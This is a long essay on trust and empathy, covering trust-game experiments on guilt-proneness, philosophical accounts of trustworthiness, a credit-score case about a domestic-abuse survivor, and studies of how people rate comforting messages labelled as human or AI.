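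The trust game mostly tests whether someone will be kind with money, but people often need to trust what someone tells them. Levine and Schweitzer (2014, *Prosocial Lies*) designed the Rely-or-Verify game to test this kind of trust. The trustee knows whether the amount of money in a jar is odd or even and sends the trustor a true or false message about it. The trustor can rely on the message or pay 50 cents to learn the truth.

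| Trustee's message | If the trustor relies: trustee / trustor | If the trustor checks: trustee / trustor |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $0.75 / $1.50 | $0.50 / $1.00 |
| Inaccurate | $1.50 / $0 | $0 / $1.00 |

A lie earns the trustee money only if the trustor relies on it. If she relies on the message with probability q, the trustee earns an average of $0.75q + $0.50(1 − q) by telling the truth and $1.50q by lying. The two are equal when q is 0.4, so a selfish trustee will lie if he expects more than 40 per cent of trustors to rely on him. The trustor gets a certain $1 by checking. If the message is accurate with probability p, she gets an average of $1.50p by relying on it, which is more than $1 only if p is above two-thirds. If both players care only about money and calculate perfectly, trustees will tell the truth two-thirds of the time and trustors will rely on them 40 per cent of the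 time.

An accurate message can come from an honest person or from someone who expects the trustor to check. In a pilot study, only 31 per cent of trustors relied on the message. With trustors this wary, a lie would have earned the trustee 47 cents on average and the truth 58 cents, so even a selfish trustee who guessed how wary they were would have had a reason to be honest.

Trustors favour kindness when deciding whether to send money in the trust game, and honesty when deciding whether to rely on someone's word in Rely-or-Verify. Levine and Schweitzer told 457 people about a sender who had faced four choices between honesty and helping someone else. In one version, the sender always told the truth, which left the other person with 25 cents each time. In the other, the sender always lied so that the other person got $1, even though two of the lies cost the sender money. In the trust game,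 57 per cent of participants sent money to the kind liar and 40 per cent to the truth-teller. In Rely-or-Verify, 37 per cent relied on the kind liar and 57 per cent on the truth-teller.

### Guilt-proneness and responsibility

The kind liar was invented, so that experiment shows whom people trust, not who is trustworthy. In the six studies of *Who Is Trustworthy?*, Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018) made every participant the trustee, paired them with a fictitious partner, and recorded who honoured the partner's trust. They expected the best predictor to be guilt-proneness, the tendency to anticipate feeling guilty about doing wrong. Highly guilt-prone people may seldom feel guilty, because they avoid doing things that would make them feel that way. In one question used to measure guilt-proneness, people imagine breaking the photocopier at work when nobody is around and leaving without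 telling anyone, then say how likely they would be to feel bad about it.

| Study | Game | Participants | Honoured trust: most / least guilt-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trust game | 401 | 65% / 36% |
| 2 | Trust game with lottery tickets | 139 | 54% / 35% |
| 3 | Rely-or-Verify | 399 | 82% / 57% |
| 4 | Trust game with lottery tickets | 292 | 52% / 33% |
| 6 | Trust game with lottery tickets | 552 | 73% / 52% |

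The first four rows compare the top and bottom quarters of participants, and the last compares the top and bottom thirds. The second study was small and its result was borderline, but the difference between groups was in the same direction throughout.

Levine and colleagues argue that guilt-prone people honour trust because they feel responsible for the person who trusts them. In their fourth study, participants first imagined being the trustee and rated what would influence their decision, then later played a similar game for real. A sense of responsibility for the partner statistically accounted for the link between guilt-proneness and returning lottery tickets. Expecting to feel guilty, happy or proud did not. But ratings of responsibility and expected guilt correlated at 0.81, so participants hardly distinguished the two, and a statistical model can't separate them very convincingly.

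The fifth study gives better evidence, because the researchers varied how much the trustee was responsible for. The partner began with $20 and sent either $2 or all of it, and the experimenter tripled the amount. When the partner sent everything, trustees who were one standard deviation more guilt-prone (a typical difference between two people) returned about $3 more of the $60. When the partner sent only $2, guilt-proneness made no difference. So guilt-prone people gave more when someone had relied on them heavily, rather than being more generous in general. However, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that trustees may also have thought they owed nothing to a partner who kept $18.

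This is close to what Karen Jones's later account requires, which is that a person respond to the fact that someone is counting on them. A person could do so without feeling much or showing the trustor any warmth.

Responsibility can also come from the situation. In the sixth study, some participants read that they had a responsibility to others and typed "I will act responsibly on Mturk today" (Mturk is the website they were working on). The rest read that everybody was looking out for themselves and that they should too. Of the least guilt-prone participants, 63 per cent returned tickets after the appeal to responsibility, compared with 39 per cent after the appeal to self-interest. Among the most guilt-prone, the figures were 86 and 61 per cent. No group played without an appeal, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the first message improving behaviour rather than the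 second making it worse. But the least guilt-prone people who had promised to act responsibly returned tickets about as often as the most guilt-prone people who had been encouraged to be selfish.

### How much would a guilt score tell a trustor?

In the third study, 84 of the 102 most guilt-prone trustees sent an accurate message, as did 51 of the 90 least guilt-prone. Among these 192 people, the most guilt-prone made up 62 per cent of those who told the truth (84 of 135) and 32 per cent of those who lied (18 of 57). A high guilt-proneness score was about twice as common among the honest trustees as among the liars, which is a likelihood ratio of about 2.

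That figure is inflated because it leaves out everyone in the middle. About 72 per cent of all 399 trustees told the truth, or roughly 287 honest people and 112 liars. The top group made up 29 per cent of the honest people and 16 per cent of the liars, which lowers the ratio to about 1.8. A trustor who learned that her partner was in this group could raise her estimate of his honesty from 72 to 82 per cent. But half of all trustees had middling guilt scores, and for them the ratio was about 1.1, so learning a partner's score would often barely change her estimate.

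A trustor also can't normally see the score. These participants answered privately and had little reason to lie about the photocopier, but a job applicant answering the same question would know what the employer wanted to hear. Levine and colleagues warn that untrustworthy people may be able to mimic guilt-proneness. The ratio of 1.8 applies to candid questionnaire answers, and nobody has worked out the equivalent figure from these studies for anything a trustor could observe, such as a colleague's profuse apology for being late.

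### What the games reveal about empathy

None of the six studies used an empathy scale, so they don't show whether guilt-prone people are more empathic than others, or whether empathy would have predicted trustworthy behaviour as well as guilt-proneness did.

The closest measure of empathy is agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. Agreeable people tend to be cooperative and concerned about others. Levine and colleagues conclude that guilt-proneness predicts trustworthiness better than any of the Big Five, but the evidence that it does better than agreeableness is thin. Their second study measured agreeableness with only two questions, one of which asked whether participants were sympathetic and warm, and the answers to the two were only weakly correlated. In the third study, which used a much better questionnaire, honesty correlated at 0.16 with guilt-proneness and at 0.15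 with agreeableness. When the analysis included all the traits together, guilt-proneness still predicted honesty and agreeableness fell just short of significance. This supports taking guilt-proneness seriously, but it gives little reason to think that sympathetic people are no more trustworthy than anyone else.

The responsibility questions also overlap with concern. One of them asked whether participants cared how much their partner earned. Someone who says she does may be expressing a sense of duty, ordinary good will, or both.

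In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies with 152,077 participants, covering six kinds of game and 51 traits, including empathy. They expected people high in empathy or guilt-proneness to return more money in the trust game, because the trustee can gain at the trustor's expense and people with either trait should care what happens to the trustor. Across all the games, the average correlations between traits and generous or cooperative behaviour ranged only from −0.18 to 0.26. If a trait is at the top of this range and scores follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with more of the trait would be more generous or cooperative in about 58 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. No trait in the analysis, empathy included, would let a trustor predict a stranger's behaviour with much confidence.

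Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, later tested the same ideas on nearly 2,500 people, who filled in questionnaires on 21 traits and played six games for real money. They reasoned that people who care about others, whatever those others have done, should behave better in situations like a self-service coffee shop where nobody checks whether customers pay. They measured this unconditional concern by what was common to seven traits, including empathy, compassion, altruism and a low willingness to exploit people. It predicted behaviour in only one of the two games chosen to test it.

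Neither project separates perspective-taking from empathic concern. Popov and Thielmann used Mark Davis's questionnaire, which has separate scales for the two. One measures whether people try to imagine how things look to a friend, while the other has statements such as "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me". But Popov and Thielmann treated empathy as one trait and then merged it with the other six, and Thielmann and colleagues also analysed empathy as a single trait. Because of this jingle fallacy, a modest correlation for "empathy" could reflect a fair one for concern and none for perspective-taking.

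Two features of the trust game suggest that concern would predict trustworthiness better than perspective-taking. The trustee loses every dollar he returns, and Longmire and Harrison found that perspective-taking stopped helping others, or began to hurt them, when one person's gain was another's loss. The trustee also has little to learn by taking the trustor's perspective, since he knows from the rules exactly what she has risked and what she hopes to get back. Perspective-taking might contribute more to trustworthiness in a marriage or an office, where a trustee first has to notice that someone is relying on him.

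### Is it untrustworthy to keep the money?

All this assumes that returning money shows trustworthiness, which is open to doubt for two reasons.

One reason people return money in trust games may be general generosity. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by the economist James Cox in which some trustees received money that a trustor had chosen to send, and others received equivalent sums that nobody had entrusted to them. The first group gave their partners $4.94 on average and the second group $2.06. Being trusted clearly mattered, but about two-fifths of what looked like trustworthiness could have been giving that some people would do anyway. Levine and colleagues cite earlier research in which such unconditional kindness explained why people who scored high on honesty and humility returned more.

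How much this problem matters depends on the account of trust. If Baier is right that trust is about good will, general kindness is not a contaminant, because a kind trustee's concern for the trustor is why she can expect her money back. If Jones's later account is right, Cox's comparison is essential, because only the additional $2.88 can reflect the trustor's dependence on the trustee.

The other doubt, a philosophical one, is whether a trustee who keeps everything is untrustworthy at all. He has followed the rules, and he never promised to return anything. On Hawley's account, trustworthiness means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, and he has none, so he may be mean without being untrustworthy. Levine and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining trustworthiness as a tendency to fulfil other people's positive expectations, including unspoken ones. But expectations alone can't create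 obligations. If a shop posts you a vase you never ordered and expects payment, you aren't untrustworthy for not paying.

The trustee is perhaps somewhere in between. He knew the rules when he agreed to play, and he knows why his partner sent the money. Rely-or-Verify is closer to everyday betrayal, because the trustee has to say something false, and people who tell others something normally vouch for its truth. But he might still reply that bluffing is part of the game, as it is in poker. The participants who typed that they would act responsibly had made something like a commitment, so their behaviour may be the best evidence here of trustworthiness in Hawley's sense.

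### Trustworthy people who show little empathy

If trustworthiness can rest on responsibility, we should expect some trustworthy people not to be very sympathetic. Kant describes one in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A man who used to enjoy helping others is so weighed down by his own sorrows that their troubles no longer move him, but he makes himself help them because it is his duty. Kant then imagines an honest man who is cold by temperament and does the same. Kant thinks such actions have a moral worth that helping from sympathy lacks.

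You can see the advantage of relying on such a man without accepting that last claim. Suppose he has promised to drive you to hospital at five in the morning. A warm-hearted friend who made the same offer may have felt very sorry for you at the time, and feel less sorry when her alarm goes off. The cold man will arrive at five, because he felt no more for you when he promised than he does now and so has no sympathy to lose.

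By "good will", Kant means a commitment to doing one's duty, which is not what Baier means by it. The cold man promotes your interests without being fond of you, and it is debatable whether that counts as concern for your sake. He easily passes Hawley's test, and the later Jones also allows that conscientiousness can make a person trustworthy. We may still want something else from our friends. In a well-known example by the philosopher Michael Stocker, a hospital patient is delighted by a visitor until he learns that the man came out of duty. The patient has reason to be hurt, but the visitor's motive gives him no reason to doubt that the man will come again.

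In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett challenged the view, which goes back to David Hume, that people care about morality because they can share what others feel. Psychopathic people seem to lack empathy and are often indifferent to morality, which appears to support Hume. Kennett replied that autistic people also have trouble with empathy, yet many are deeply conscientious. If a lack of empathy caused the psychopath's indifference, autistic people ought to be indifferent too. She concluded that moral concern can come from wanting to find out what one has reason to do, and to do it, much as Kant thought.

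Victoria McGeer accepted that many autistic people are strongly moral but doubted that reason alone explains it. She suggested that they may be moved by a passion for order, which is a feeling, though not sympathy. A more basic objection is that Kennett's argument treats difficulty in reading people as a general lack of empathy. In *Who Cares?*, Rogers and colleagues (2007) gave Davis's questionnaire to adults with Asperger syndrome, which doctors now diagnose as autism. These adults scored lower than the comparison group on perspective-taking but about the same on empathic concern, and they reported more personal distress. If this pattern is typical, many autistic people feel concern that others fail to see, so they are poor examples of trustworthiness without concern.

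A trustor who relies on displays of empathy will misjudge people who rarely show warmth for reasons unrelated to trustworthiness. Suppose that 80 per cent of trustworthy people and 40 per cent of untrustworthy people respond warmly when someone tells them about a problem. If a trustor is 80 per cent sure that a man is trustworthy and he responds flatly, the likelihood ratio is 20/60, or one third, and her confidence should fall to 57 per cent. But suppose he belongs to a group in which 90 per cent of people respond flatly, whether or not they are trustworthy. The ratio for him is then 90/90, or 1, and her confidence should stay at 80 per cent. A common mistake is to lower it anyway, by applying a ratio that holds for most people to someone whose manner has a different cause.

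Judging trustworthiness by how much someone seems to care can mislead the person judging and be unfair to the person judged. For example, you might need to leave a key with a neighbour while you're away. The man upstairs has taken in your parcels for six years without losing one. When you told him your sister was ill, he looked at the floor and asked which hospital she was in. The woman across the hall, who moved in last month, took your hand and said she knew exactly how you felt. If you give her the key because she seems to care more, you let half a minute of conversation outweigh six years of evidence. You also treat him as a risk when he has done nothing to deserve it, and you give him no chance to show you that you were wrong. He may well work out why you didn't choose him.

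## A borrower with a bad credit record: the judge who does not take your view

If you pass over the man upstairs, you ignore a good record because of an awkward manner. A bad record can mislead too. In 2020 a woman signing as GH wrote to Anna Tims, an advice columnist at the *Guardian*, about a low credit score that was stopping her from buying a home. In 2016 she had missed three payments on her student overdraft, and her bank had registered a default. At the time she was living with an abusive, controlling partner. She had no money of her own, and her maternity pay went straight to him. She learned of the default only after leaving him, and immediately began paying off the debt at £60 a month. Tims called the score a "blunt instrument" that records the default "without the circumstances".

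In *The Empathy Gap*, D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney (2022) use GH's letter to argue that software can forecast behaviour but cannot assess trustworthiness. A lender has to decide whether to trust GH, but GH also has to decide whether to trust the verdict. In the second decision, she is the trustor, and the judge, whether a person or a program, is the trustee she is counting on to be fair to her.

### Forecasts and excuses

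A forecast concerns what GH will do, while an assessment of her trustworthiness also concerns why she acted as she did. D'Cruz and colleagues imagine software that finds that people in Tottenham are more likely to repay loans when the local football team is winning. This would improve its forecasts, but a defeat does not excuse a missed payment. If abuse turned out to predict nothing, software designed only for accurate forecasts would not use it, but the abuse would still excuse GH's missed payments.

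Their other example shows why a track record needs interpretation. Suppose a friend promises to collect you from the airport but instead has to rush her partner to hospital with a severe allergic reaction. She has broken her commitment, but that doesn't make her untrustworthy. You would have more reason to worry about someone who left a partner in danger to keep an appointment. Now suppose she does come, but only because a radio story about airports reminded her. She did what you expected, but you have little reason to rely on her next time.

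An excuse often improves the forecast as well. Suppose that 5 per cent of conscientious borrowers and 40 per cent of careless ones miss three payments. A lender that was 80 per cent sure a borrower was conscientious should be only 33 per cent sure after seeing three missed payments. But a borrower whose partner takes all her income will probably miss the payments however conscientious she is. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the lender should stay about 80 per cent sure. Even a lender that cares only about getting its money back has a reason to find out about GH's partner.

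The difference between predicting whether GH will repay and assessing her character is clearer if she applies for the loan while she still lives with him. She is as conscientious as ever, but he will take the money, so the lender would be right to refuse her but not to think badly of her. A careless man whose mother pays all his bills is a safe borrower even though he isn't trustworthy.

D'Cruz and colleagues argue that people inevitably experience being classed as "too risky" as a judgment of their character, even if a lender means the credit score only as a forecast. They also warn that distrust can be self-fulfilling. They cite an experiment in which people whose faces looked trustworthy to strangers behaved more honestly in a game, apparently because they expected others to trust them. Even if lenders explained more clearly what a score measures, GH would still be paying rent on a flat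 that doesn't suit her.

### Does the judge's effort make the verdict more trustworthy?

The argument for wanting an empathic judge runs roughly as follows:

1. A fair verdict on someone's trustworthiness has to separate lapses that reflect her character from lapses that she can excuse.
2. To do this, the judge has to understand her reasons and decide whether they excuse her.
3. People do this by imagining the situation from her perspective.
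4. Software that forecasts repayment doesn't, and it takes account of an excuse only if that improves the forecast.
5. So GH has more reason to trust the verdict of a judge who makes the effort to see her side.

The third step overstates the role of imagination. Tims knew about the abuse because GH told her in a letter; the credit file didn't mention it. Tims then needed to recognise that someone whose partner controls her money is not to blame for missing payments, which a person can know without imagining GH's life.

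D'Cruz and colleagues would reply that deciding what counts as an excuse takes "normative competence", which in their view includes the ability to take the perspective of the person being judged. This is plausible for whoever first recognises an unfamiliar excuse, but other people can then apply what that person has understood.

Empathy might also help a judge to decide whether to believe GH. Cardiff University's *How Empathy Promotes Trust* (2017) gives the example of a woman who says that her colleagues' compliments on her "beautiful accent" irritate her. If you imagine hearing the compliments as she does, and feel a little irritated yourself, you will find it hard to think that she is simply touchy or wrong, and you will be more willing to believe her next time.

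But a failed attempt to take someone's perspective can make things worse. A sequel, Cardiff University's *How Empathy Inhibits Trust* (2017), argues that when people try to see something from another person's side and fail, they tend to conclude that there is nothing to see. To believe the other person anyway, they would have to accept that their own imagination or feelings are at fault. A loan officer who has always had her own bank account might try to picture GH's situation, wonder why she didn't just ring the bank, and end up doubting the whole story. GH might do better with an officer who had never tried to imagine it but knew that controlling partners often take charge of money and post.

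### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that any rule based on averages will be wrong about some people, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. If a popular hiring program underrates an applicant, it may do so at every firm that uses it, whereas human employers make different mistakes. So decision-makers should not presume that a rule fits the person in front of them, and the more harm a mistake would do, the more carefully they must check. A landlord can ban pets without asking about a particular dog, but in 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled out mandatory death sentences because they ignored the offender's character and circumstances. Someone who invokes this right to be an exception does not have to prove that the rule is wrong about her, but she may still lose.

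This right does not require empathy. The UK government's *Financial Inclusion Strategy*, published in 2025, describes how Capital One lets some applicants share their bank account data if it would have turned them down on their credit files alone. Most of those who share it qualify for pre-approval. The lender learns more about each applicant without anyone having to imagine being in the applicant's position.

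Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024), in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, argue that the method of judgment matters as well as the result. If a lender decided by picking 0 or 1 at random, GH might get her loan, but the lender would not have honoured her right, because her circumstances would have played no part in the decision. They distinguish three methods that a judge could use:

| Method | How it would treat GH |
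|---|---|
| Correlational prediction | Looks at how people with similar records went on to behave |
| Theory-based assessment | Applies general beliefs about how mental states cause behaviour, such as that fear makes people hide problems |
| Empathy | Uses the judge's own mind to simulate how the situation looked to GH in particular |

Kidder and colleagues do not rank these methods and think people should combine them. But they believe that language models can use only the first, and that empathy is the best at noticing how one person's case differs from others that look like it.

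The random lender is a weak argument for empathy because it shows only that GH's circumstances must influence the verdict. They would also influence it if an official applied a written exemption for victims of abuse, or if a program read her letter and changed its answer. Kidder and colleagues themselves asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, about a job candidate who had taken time off to care for a dying parent, and it leaned towards reconsidering the candidate.

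They therefore also appeal to respect. Empathy is hard work that people often avoid, so making the effort to understand someone is a way of honouring and caring about her. Accuracy is no substitute for that. They leave open whether this effort is valuable in itself or only for its results.

Suppose two loan officers both wrongly refuse GH, one after spending an afternoon on her letter and the other after glancing at it. She has less reason to complain about the first. But a third officer, who has read forty such letters, might recognise the excuse in a minute and approve the loan. GH would be right to prefer the third officer, even though that officer made little effort. Effort seems to show respect mainly when a judge needs it to reach a fair decision.

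It can also be hard on GH, who has to describe the abuse to a stranger. The UK government notes that survivors can find it very stressful to repeat distressing details to insurers. A lender might show her more respect by not making her describe the abuse again.

Even when effort shows respect, it may not show good will. A conscientious officer may study GH's letter closely because that is his job, without caring what happens to her. On Karen Jones's later account, he could still be trustworthy, since he gives weight to the fact that she is counting on him.

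### The trouble with a spotlight

The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that empathy is "innumerate and myopic" because it works like a spotlight, lighting up one person and leaving larger groups in the dark. The philosopher Jesse Prinz likewise argues that empathy is a poor moral guide because we feel it more readily for people who are close to us or like us. D'Cruz and colleagues accept these biases and agree that a spotlight is the wrong tool for distributing disaster relief, but argue that it is the right one for judging a single person's character, where we want the judge to notice the details.

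This reply deals with Bloom's point about numbers better than with the point about favouritism. A loan officer judges one person at a time but hundreds in a year, and some will be easier for her to imagine than others. GH wrote a clear and moving letter, but a man with the same history who writes badly and sounds sullen on the phone may not get the benefit of the same excuse.

Some evidence suggests that sympathy can sway even professional judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) revisit an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated war crimes appeal. Some judges read about a defendant who deeply regretted the violence and had worked for reconciliation, and others about one who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. The legal question was the same in both versions. When precedent supported conviction, all the judges with the remorseless defendant upheld it, compared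 with 40 per cent of those with the remorseful one. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o, given each version of the case 25 times, upheld the conviction in 96 per cent of runs for one version and 100 per cent for the other.

There were only about eight judges per version, and Posner and Saran point out that remorse might have some legal relevance. The result also did not recur in a study of 61 federal judges, who had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Making one side more sympathetic, for example by describing a paramedic instead of a drug dealer, did not influence them. But they applied the correct law only 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that GPT-5 applied it every time.

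This consistency would help GH only if the rules favored her. If a default counts for six years under the rules, whatever the reason, a judge who always follows them will always turn her down. Posner and Saran note that human judges may sometimes depart from the law in pursuit of justice, and that this may be part of how the law develops.

### Can a rule show good will?

Suppose that 100 borrowers all missed payments because of abuse, and that half of them remind a loan officer of herself. She excuses 90 per cent of that half and 30 per cent of the others, or 60 borrowers in all. A written rule that requires only proof of abuse excuses 80 per cent of each half, or 80 borrowers. In this invented example, a borrower should ask for the rule unless they know that the officer will identify with them.

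The people who wrote the rule may have done so out of concern for borrowers they will never meet and might not like. If so, the rule reflects more good will than the decisions of an officer who is moved only by people like herself. A borrower can't be sure of this from the rule alone, since a lender might adopt the same exemption to please a regulator.

According to the UK government, lenders, charities and Britain's largest credit reference agencies are working on a rule of this kind to change how "coerced debt" appears on survivors' credit files. In May 2026 the Treasury minister Rachel Blake said in *Financial Services* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that this work was continuing. One difficulty is making sure survivors can confirm that it is safe for a lender to change their files. Those designing the rule could easily overlook the danger of an unsafe change if they imagined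 survivors' needs without asking them. New York became the eighth US state to offer survivors a way out of coerced debt, according to CBS News' *Her ex racked up $7,000 of credit card debt, crumbling her finances* (2026).

A rule based on the British strategy's description of coerced debt might still not cover GH. The strategy describes it as borrowing that an abuser forces or tricks someone into, or fraudulently signs them up for, or arrears that he runs up on a joint account. GH fell behind on what seems to have been her own student overdraft, because her partner had her money. Her excuse is just as good, but if the rule didn't cover it, she would need someone with the authority to decide that it should apply to her too. A lender could use the rule for most survivors and let the rest appeal to a person, so that nobody had to depend entirely on being easy to sympathise with.

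### Language models and excuses

Both papers by D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney make claims about AI that are now out of date. In 2022 they wrote that no existing system could reason about moral excuses. In 2024 they cited evidence that language models failed when tests of understanding other minds were changed in simple ways. For example, a model might correctly predict that a misleading label would fool someone about a container's contents, but make the same prediction when the container was transparent.

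By 2026 leading models matched people on many such tests, according to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), though they did not always act on their correct predictions. They can also use such predictions to compete. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play games against programs that tried to outguess them. GPT-5 did about as well as people in one game and better in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where it adapted to how many steps ahead its opponent was reasoning.

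How models do this is less clear. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside a medium-sized model as it worked out what someone with a false belief would think. Part of the network tracked the mismatch between the belief and reality, and seemed to do the same for things without minds, such as an out-of-date photograph. The model may also have machinery specific to beliefs, but it does not seem to rely only on representing what another person thinks.

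Models can now take account of excuses too. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose a building as a target, and the platoon leader orders the strike. Only the platoon leader knows there are workers inside. The questions varied whether people acted freely, knew what would happen and could have prevented it, the kinds of facts that excuse GH. The models' answers agreed only partly with those of two psychology experts, and larger models agreed more.

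Excusing people too readily would also be a fault. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models judged patients' responsibility for unhealthy behaviour much as people did, and that both models and people were more lenient towards patients who had stopped the behaviour after their diagnosis. But the models were much less willing than people to say that anyone was at fault. If a model excuses GH and would also excuse a man who blames his missed payments on Tottenham losing, a lender learns very little about her from its verdict.

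The wording of a story can also change a model's verdict. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts that people had posted online for strangers to judge. Changing trivial details altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as the models' inconsistency would produce. Retelling a conflict from a different point of view, for instance in the third person, altered 24.3 per cent. When the narrator added that they didn't think they had done anything wrong, the models often blamed them more.

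Stronger models have since replaced these four, and the study did not test whether people would be more consistent. But if GH's application went to a model like these, the result could depend on whether she told her own story or a debt adviser told it for her. Saying truthfully that the missed payments were not her fault might even count against her.

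## The same comforting message, labelled human or AI

Retelling GH's story from another point of view could change a model's verdict on her. Psychologists have run the reverse experiment with comforting messages, keeping the words the same and changing only the stated author. Any difference in readers' responses must then come from what they believe about the author.

### One reply, two authors

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies of this kind with 6,282 participants. In the first, they told some people that an AI would respond to them and others that another participant would. People described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. GPT-4 wrote every reply. Those who believed that another participant had written it rated it as more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations. If you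 picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought a human had replied would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model and found a gap of 0.47. Replies labelled AI still averaged more than 8 out of 10 for empathy. Zhao also asked about mutual warmth, feeling uplifted, and mutual trust and respect. The combined score for these was 78 out of 100 when people credited the reply to a human and 70 when they credited it to an AI.

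The penalty depends on what the reply expresses. In a later study, Rubin and colleagues had the model write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or concern. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that emphasised understanding scored almost the same under both labels, but the other two kinds scored higher when readers thought a person had written them.

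This makes sense if readers consider what each sentence is evidence of. Someone who reads "you must have felt humiliated in front of your team" can check it against her own feelings, whoever wrote it. But "I hate that this happened to you" is true only if the writer hates it, so she has to judge it by what she believes about the writer.

### Better wording against a worse label

The psychologist Desmond Ong and his co-authors call this drop in ratings the "AI penalty" in their review, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026). They contrast it with the "AI advantage", in which people tend to rate comforting text by language models as more empathic than text by humans.

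Mark Thornton, a psychologist quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, compares the AI advantage to averaging a crowd's guesses of a cow's weight. Individual errors cancel out, and a model that has learned from countless people's messages loses the awkwardness of any one writer. If he is right, a well-judged reply from a model reflects how people in general comfort each other, and it would not be evidence that any particular person cares about the reader.

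When readers know who really wrote each text, the two effects pull against each other:

AI's lead under true labels = lead from better wording − penalty from the label

In an early test, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had participants describe a difficult situation and then read a reply from a person or from Bing Chat, correctly or incorrectly labelled as human or AI. Participants felt more heard by the chatbot's replies than by the human ones, but they felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. When the labels were correct, they felt about equally heard by both sources.

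Later studies with outside readers found that the wording of AI replies raised their ratings more than the AI label lowered them. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked people to judge replies to someone else's story. In two of their four experiments, some readers knew who had written each reply and others did not. The human writers were either people selected for their compassionate replies or volunteers trained to answer a crisis line.

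In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In two preregistered experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, they varied whether the advice was labelled as human or AI, independently of who had actually written it.

| Comparison (five-point scales) | AI's lead without labels, or with the same label on both | AI's lead under true labels |
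|---|---|---|
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues: compassion, against selected writers | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues: compassion, against crisis responders | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment: quality of advice | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment: quality of advice | 0.59 | about 0.28 |

In these four comparisons, correctly labelling the messages as human or AI removed about 40 to 60 per cent of AI's lead. So the author mattered a good deal to readers, but the wording mattered more.

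Festor and colleagues describe the evidence for a label penalty as limited. In their first experiment, no difference between labels was statistically significant. In the second, the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's quality from 3.91 to 3.60. It also lowered ratings of whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences, from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no significant effect on whether the author seemed to detect the friend's feelings or to be motivated to engage with them.

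But Festor and colleagues used a strict threshold for significance, 1 per cent instead of the usual 5. In the first experiment, average ratings were lower with the AI label than with the human label on all four measures, for both kinds of text. That looks more like a small penalty than no penalty. The labels were also easy to miss. The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 initial participants because they could not correctly recall what they had been told. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page.

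The task may also have kept the penalty small. Readers can judge whether advice about a break-up is sensible without caring who wrote it, and this advice wasn't written for them. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, by contrast, people had just told someone about their own troubles. The penalty may also have been small because Festor and colleagues picked texts that earlier readers had found especially human.

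Being the recipient can't fully explain the penalty, since Ovsyannikova and colleagues' outside readers also rated replies lower when they were labelled as AI. But those readers saw a human reply and an AI reply side by side, which may have drawn their attention to who wrote each one.

### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's reply

Outside the laboratory, people usually decide whom to turn to before they see any reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would reply, and always told them the truth about the source. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in several situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. For each situation, they chose a source, read a reply from it and rated the reply. In the fourth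 study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. Several hours later they received up to two replies, one from each source they had chosen.

| Study | Human writers | Participants | Chose the human | AI's lead in rated empathy (1–7) | AI's lead in perceived effort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five research assistants | 152 | 57% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
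| 2 | The same five | 196 | 58% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Selected good writers and crisis responders | 195 | 62% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4 | A different stranger for each participant | 148 | 58% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The rating in the first study also covers how comforted and cared for people felt. Wenger and colleagues call it a paradox that people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher.

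The choices and the ratings may measure different things. Participants chose knowing only whether the author would be a human or an AI, but they rated the messages after reading them. Someone might likewise open her brother's letter before a counsellor's and still find the counsellor's more comforting. The preference for humans was also modest, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies picked the AI most of the time.

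AI's lead shrank when the human writers were better or were writing to a real person. Each research assistant in the first two studies had to write 40 replies to imaginary people, which is very different from how a friend writes.

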